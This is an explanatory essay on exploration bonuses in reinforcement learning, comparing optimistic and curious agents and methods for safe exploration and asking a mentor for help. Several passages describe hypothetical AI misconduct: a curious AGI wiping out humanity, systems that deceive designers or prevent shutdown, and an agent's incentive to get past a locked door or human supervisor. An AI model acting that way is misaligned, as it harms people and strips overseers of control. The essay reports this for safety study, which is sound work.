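Agents with different exploration bonuses can solve equally many problems but do different amounts of damage during or after learning. The case for optimism being safer is that an optimistic agent explores only to do a defined task better, so it has no reason to keep exploring once it knows the best way to do that task. A curious agent also seeks novelty for its own sake, and may keep doing so long after it has learned the task.

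### Why curiosity worries alignment researchers

In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an online series last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as a human brain does. Byrnes thinks such a system may need a built-in curiosity drive, because a system that starts out knowing nothing has little else to push it towards learning. It may then pursue its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. In Byrnes's example, an AGI is so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits. A bonus that fades with familiarity wouldn't necessarily help, since there are always new digits of π to calculate.

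*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) raises a similar worry, that a superintelligent system might destroy the Earth "simply because such a thing has never been done before". It also points out that a curious agent in a video game learns to avoid dying only because death sends it back to the start of the level, where nothing is new to it. An agent outside a game lacks even this protection, because nothing sends it back to a familiar starting point.

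Byrnes doesn't conclude that designers should leave curiosity out. They can probably turn the drive off without making a system less capable once it is intelligent enough to look for information as a means to an end. An AGI that wants to invent a better solar cell has reason to read about materials even without a curiosity drive. The risk is that designers turn the drive off too late. They may have to find the right time by trial and error, and Byrnes has no good answer to how they could do that safely with systems that might be deceiving them.

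The information-seeking that remains after the switch is close to what the optimism tradition aims for, which supports the proposal to replace curiosity. But the same chapter gives a reason to expect less from that proposal. A capable system with almost any long-term goal, such as curing cancer, has reasons to gain knowledge and resources and to prevent people from shutting it down. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Removing the curiosity drive takes away one motive for dangerous exploration but leaves these others. Byrnes's warning about curiosity is also an argument about future systems, not a finding from experiments.

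### A door with a 5 percent chance of ruin

Optimism also has its own danger, because an optimistic agent assumes the best about whatever it doesn't know, including places from which it can't return. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, made this criticism of R-max, which treats untried actions optimistically and so makes no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. The random actions of ε-greedy are no better. The agenda added that methods that explore coherently over long periods could do even more harm. If there were a cliff behind the ten gates from the first example, a robot with a good exploration bonus would head straight for it, while a robot that moves at random would almost never get that far.

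To see how different agents treat such a risk, suppose the apple robot is picking 3 kilograms a step in the far orchard. Staying there forever is worth 30 at the usual discount of 0.9. An untried door leads to a third orchard that yields 3.4 kilograms a step. Going through the door takes one step, during which the robot picks nothing. One time in twenty, the floor behind the door gives way and the robot falls into a pit, where it never picks another apple.

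A Bayes-optimal robot given these odds values the door at 0.9 × 0.95 × 34 = 29.1. That is less than 30, so the robot stays where it is. R-max isn't given the odds, so it values the untried door at 50, as it did the untried crossing, and goes through. A third kind of robot is also given the odds, but it adds a count bonus of β/√(n + 1) when choosing an action, where n is the number of times it has tried that action. It has picked apples 10,000 times.

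| Robot | Value of the door | Value of picking | Highest chance of ruin it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-max | 50 | 30 | Any |
| Count bonus, β = 10 | 39.07 | 30.10 | 34% |
| Count bonus, β = 1 | 30.07 | 30.01 | 5.2% |
| Bayes-optimal | 29.07 | 30 | 2% |

The count bonus makes the robot accept more danger than the apples justify, whether we call the bonus optimism or curiosity. R-max also makes the trip more than once. Suppose it needs 50 tries before it treats an action as known, and it can walk back from the third orchard by a safe path. It then keeps going through the door, and its chance of surviving all 50 trips is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

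A PAC-MDP guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Every policy earns nothing in the pit, so a robot at the bottom is behaving optimally whatever it does.

The Bayes-optimal robot is only as careful as its reward makes it. If the third orchard yielded 4 kilograms a step, the door would be worth 34.2 and the robot would take the 5 percent risk, although its owner might object. If falling also carried a penalty of 1,000 kilograms, roughly the value an owner might put on a lost robot, the door would be worth −10.8 and the robot would stay.

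Curiosity can even discourage the jump. A robot that falls into a pit will see nothing new from then on, so a curious robot that knows about the pit and plans ahead has a reason to avoid it. That protection disappears if the robot doesn't know about the pit, or if it has never fallen before and cares mainly about the next few steps.

### The cost of trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that finding the best behaviour in the end conflicts with avoiding ruin along the way if an agent has to succeed in every world it might be in.

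Much of the theory of exploration avoids the conflict by assuming that the world is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They allow any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds that change over time or never return to the same state. They keep rewards between 0 and 1 and scale values so that a value of 1 means getting the maximum reward forever.

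An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak in one respect, because the agent only has to do as well as it still can after its mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the real world never approaches 1, which the paper calls the No Heaven Assumption.

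The first step in the argument is that such an agent must try everything. Suppose a robot has gone through the door ten times and will never do so again, although it keeps getting the chance. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical to the real one except that an eleventh trip brings the maximum reward forever. Because the robot never makes that trip, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world it is always one trip away from a value of 1, but by the No Heaven Assumption the value it achieves stays well below 1. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore go through the door infinitely often. The same reasoning covers every computable course of action, of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

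The imaginary paradise resembles the one in R-max and in the Garden of Eden algorithm, but this agent only has to be unable to rule it out, not to believe in it.

If each attempt at some course of action has at least a 5 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 0.6 percent, and over unlimited attempts it falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. So the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time.

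The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't cover R-max, which stops testing an action after a fixed number of tries and whose guarantee holds only in small, finite worlds. But the risk from even rare exploration adds up. In an earlier example, UCB1 pulled a poor machine about 51 times between the 100,000th step and the millionth. If each of those pulls had a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, it would have only a 60 percent chance of surviving them all.

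The theorem applies to both curious and optimistic agents. Cohen and colleagues review three agents that are asymptotically optimal in general worlds. One uses Thompson sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore to maximise information gain. All three try everything, even when the No Heaven Assumption fails. The guarantee of asymptotic optimality dooms them, and an agent can pursue that guarantee through either curiosity or optimism.

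A Bayes-optimal agent can escape this because it is allowed to stop exploring. In another of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

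The Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring and miss a better life, which earlier counted against it as a standard for bonuses. In a dangerous world, stopping can also keep it alive. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Optimism inside a safe region

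A designer who knows everything that could go wrong can simply program the agent to avoid it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that takes over whenever the helicopter flies too close to the ground. This becomes impractical when an agent runs a power grid and nobody can list all the possible failures in advance, so the agent has to learn what is dangerous without trying it.

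Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, propose SafeOpt, a method that searches for a system's best setting while keeping every setting it tries above a safety threshold. Its proposed uses include medical treatment, where a bad setting could hurt the patient. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings usually give similar results, so measuring one setting also narrows the confidence intervals of similar settings.

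Suppose the robot has to find a good speed for a steep track while keeping its grip score at or above zero. It has driven at 2 kilometres an hour, where its confidence interval for the score runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Its designers know that the score changes by at most 0.3 for each extra kilometre an hour. In the worst case the score reaches zero at 2 + 0.6/0.3 = 4 kilometres an hour, so the robot can certify every speed up to 4. If it then drives at 4 and finds a score of at least 0.3, it can certify speeds up to 5.

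Within the certified set, SafeOpt looks for settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge the set. A setting might be the best if the upper end of its interval is above the lower end of every other safe setting's interval. As an example of enlarging the set, a true score of 0.8 at 2 kilometres an hour would let the robot certify speeds up to about 4.7, so measuring again at 2 could be worthwhile. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting of either kind. It uses the lower end of each interval to decide what is safe and the upper end to decide what is worth trying. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts the method to tune a flying robot's controller. This version uses the model's intervals directly, so it doesn't need a known limit on how fast the score can change.

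SafeOpt converges on the best setting it can reach safely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a similar result for several separate safety constraints, with the final setting within a chosen margin ε of the best reachable one. The method can't reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe range. It avoids the conflict in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues because it isn't guaranteed to find the best behaviour overall.

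The guarantees hold only with high probability, and only if the agent starts with at least one setting it knows to be safe, the assumed smoothness is correct, and the intervals are wide enough. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves safety and near-optimality within the reachable region without requiring a known limit on the rate of change. It criticises most earlier algorithms for replacing the theoretical width with a fixed number, which leaves their guarantees meaning little in practice. Engineers do the same with the β in MBIE-EB, but an interval that is too narrow around a reward may make the agent miss a good option, while one that is too narrow around a danger may make it certify a fatal option as safe.

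### The same constraint around curiosity

SafeOpt explores to improve a score. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) present SafeMDP, an algorithm that explores safely without a score to improve. It sends an agent through an unknown world to find out which places are safe. They tested it on terrain maps, with a rover as the agent.

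The rover may enter a place only if the model certifies it as safe, the rover can reach it by a safe route, and there is a safe way back. A hollow with steep sides might meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Among the places that meet all three and might enlarge the safe region, the rover goes to the one it is most uncertain about, because it can learn most there.

That is essentially curiosity. With high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe place and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes a safe starting area, a smooth safety measure and known, predictable effects for each action. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) likewise combines an information-seeking rule with a model that separates safe from unsafe regions, and proves an upper bound on the probability of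 failure.

Both methods reward only uncertainty about things a Gaussian process can model, so they don't show that every curiosity reward is compatible with safety. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give a more general construction:

maximise the expected sum of (reward + bonus)

subject to: probability of being able to return home ≥ δ

The bonus can be any function of the agent's beliefs about each action. Moldovan and Abbeel mention the R-max bonus and Kolter and Ng's 1/n bonus, and an immediate information-gain reward would also fit. The constraint doesn't include the bonus, so whether a plan is permitted doesn't depend on why the agent chose it.

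For the risky door, suppose δ is 0.9 and the walk back is safe. If the robot plans two trips, the probability that it can return is 0.95², or 0.9025, which is just enough. A third trip would lower this to 0.857, which violates the constraint. Whether the door counts as safe therefore depends on how often the robot plans to use it.

The robot also needs to know which route is likely to lead home. Suppose it can drop into a cellar with two tunnels, one leading home and the other to a dead end, and it can't tell which is which. A route home exists in both possible worlds, but the robot would have to guess. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with probability δ when averaged over all the worlds the robot considers possible. Finding such plans exactly is NP-hard, which in practice makes it too slow for large problems, so they use a stricter condition that a computer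 can check efficiently. Because the condition is stricter, the robot sometimes rejects plans that are safe.

In the experiments, which included a simulated Martian landscape, the constrained agent explored better than ordinary methods. An agent that gets stuck early doesn't see much, so safety also helped exploration here.

#### Optimistic about reward, cautious about cost

A related approach treats the task as a constrained MDP, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward and the total cost is limited. An agent can then use the upper ends of its confidence intervals for both, which makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

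*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) follows this pattern with a strict ban on dangerous actions instead of a cost limit. The agent works out an optimistic policy but follows it only once it can show that the policy is safe. Until then, it tries other actions that would help it determine this. With high probability, the agent stays safe and achieves a PAC-MDP guarantee. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) similarly adapts an existing bandit algorithm so that the agent respects its safety constraints at every stage of learning.

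To avoid harmful actions, an agent needs some source of knowledge besides trial and error. To be 95 percent confident that an action destroys it less than once in 100 tries, the agent would need about 300 tries without an accident. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 100, it would have a 95 percent chance of being destroyed during the test. "Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies" therefore gives the agent a set of actions it knows to be safe and a measure of how similar other actions are to them. The smoothness assumption in SafeOpt likewise lets it use results from actions it has tried to infer whether similar ones are safe. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

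### Asking for help

An agent without such knowledge can rely on someone who has it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. Most of the time it takes the action it currently believes will earn the most reward. Otherwise, it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, pick the next action. The probability that it defers to the mentor rises with the information it expects to gain about the world and about how the mentor behaves.

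In the long run, Mentee's probability of asking for help is guaranteed to fall to zero, and its reward is guaranteed to be at least what the mentor would earn from the same position.

The first holds because the agent has a limited amount to learn. An agent that starts with four equally likely models of the world can expect to gain at most two bits of information about which one is right. If it kept asking for help with some fixed probability because it still expected to learn, its expected gain would eventually exceed that limit. The second holds because by then the agent accurately predicts what following the mentor would earn. If its own plans earned less, it would notice and change them.

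The proofs assume that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that the agent cares little about the very distant future. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the proofs don't guarantee that the agent is safe overall, because it can still walk into a trap while exploiting if it wrongly believes that a place is harmless.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever, and reward dispensers gave 1 point three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor, while relying on the mentor for about 7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until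 they fell into traps. This was an easy case because the mentor knew every trap, whereas a human expert may not recognise every danger.

Mentee uses information gain, a common curiosity reward, to decide when to let its mentor choose an action. BayesExp and Inq also use information gain, but they choose their exploratory actions themselves, and this leads them into the traps.

In small, finite worlds, an agent can be stricter. Cohen and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, apply the same remedy to online learning, where a learner decides each new case as it arrives.

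People can give an agent only limited help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent may explore too often or too fast for people to check each action, so it has to judge for itself which actions are risky enough to ask about. An agent with less incentive to explore also asks for help less often, so a bonus that stops when the task no longer needs exploration has some advantage.

### What the source of the bonus still changes

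If the same constraint can limit an agent with either bonus, most of the safety comes from the constraint. Merely replacing a novelty reward with R-max would leave an agent just as willing to go through the door. But the two agents would still differ in three ways under the same constraint.

The first is exposure. No certificate of safety is perfect, and both bonuses send an agent to unfamiliar places, where its model of danger has the least data. Suppose the certificate is wrong about one new place in 10,000, and each error is fatal. An agent that visits 50 new places then has a 0.5 percent chance of being destroyed, and one that visits 1,000 has almost a 10 percent chance. Optimism lowers this risk if the task lets the agent ignore most places, though it helps little while rewards are still rare. SafeMDP aims to explore everything it can reach safely, while the agent that uses analogies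 tries only what it needs to find the best policy.

The agents can also behave differently once they have learned the task. With a curiosity reward that doesn't fade, the agent keeps probing the edges of its safe region for as long as it runs. An optimistic agent probes them less and less often, or stops. Designers can reduce this difference by setting the weight on curiosity to zero, provided the agent's value estimates no longer include the old bonus.

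The last difference concerns agents capable enough to look for a way around the constraint. In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, the agent never considers a forbidden plan, so it has no reason to look for one. But when people enforce a constraint from outside, such as with a locked door or a human supervisor, any agent that could earn more reward beyond it has an incentive to get past it. An optimistic agent loses this incentive once it is confident that the best solution lies inside the permitted region. For an agent that seeks novelty, the incentive grows as the permitted region becomes familiar, because everything new is then outside.
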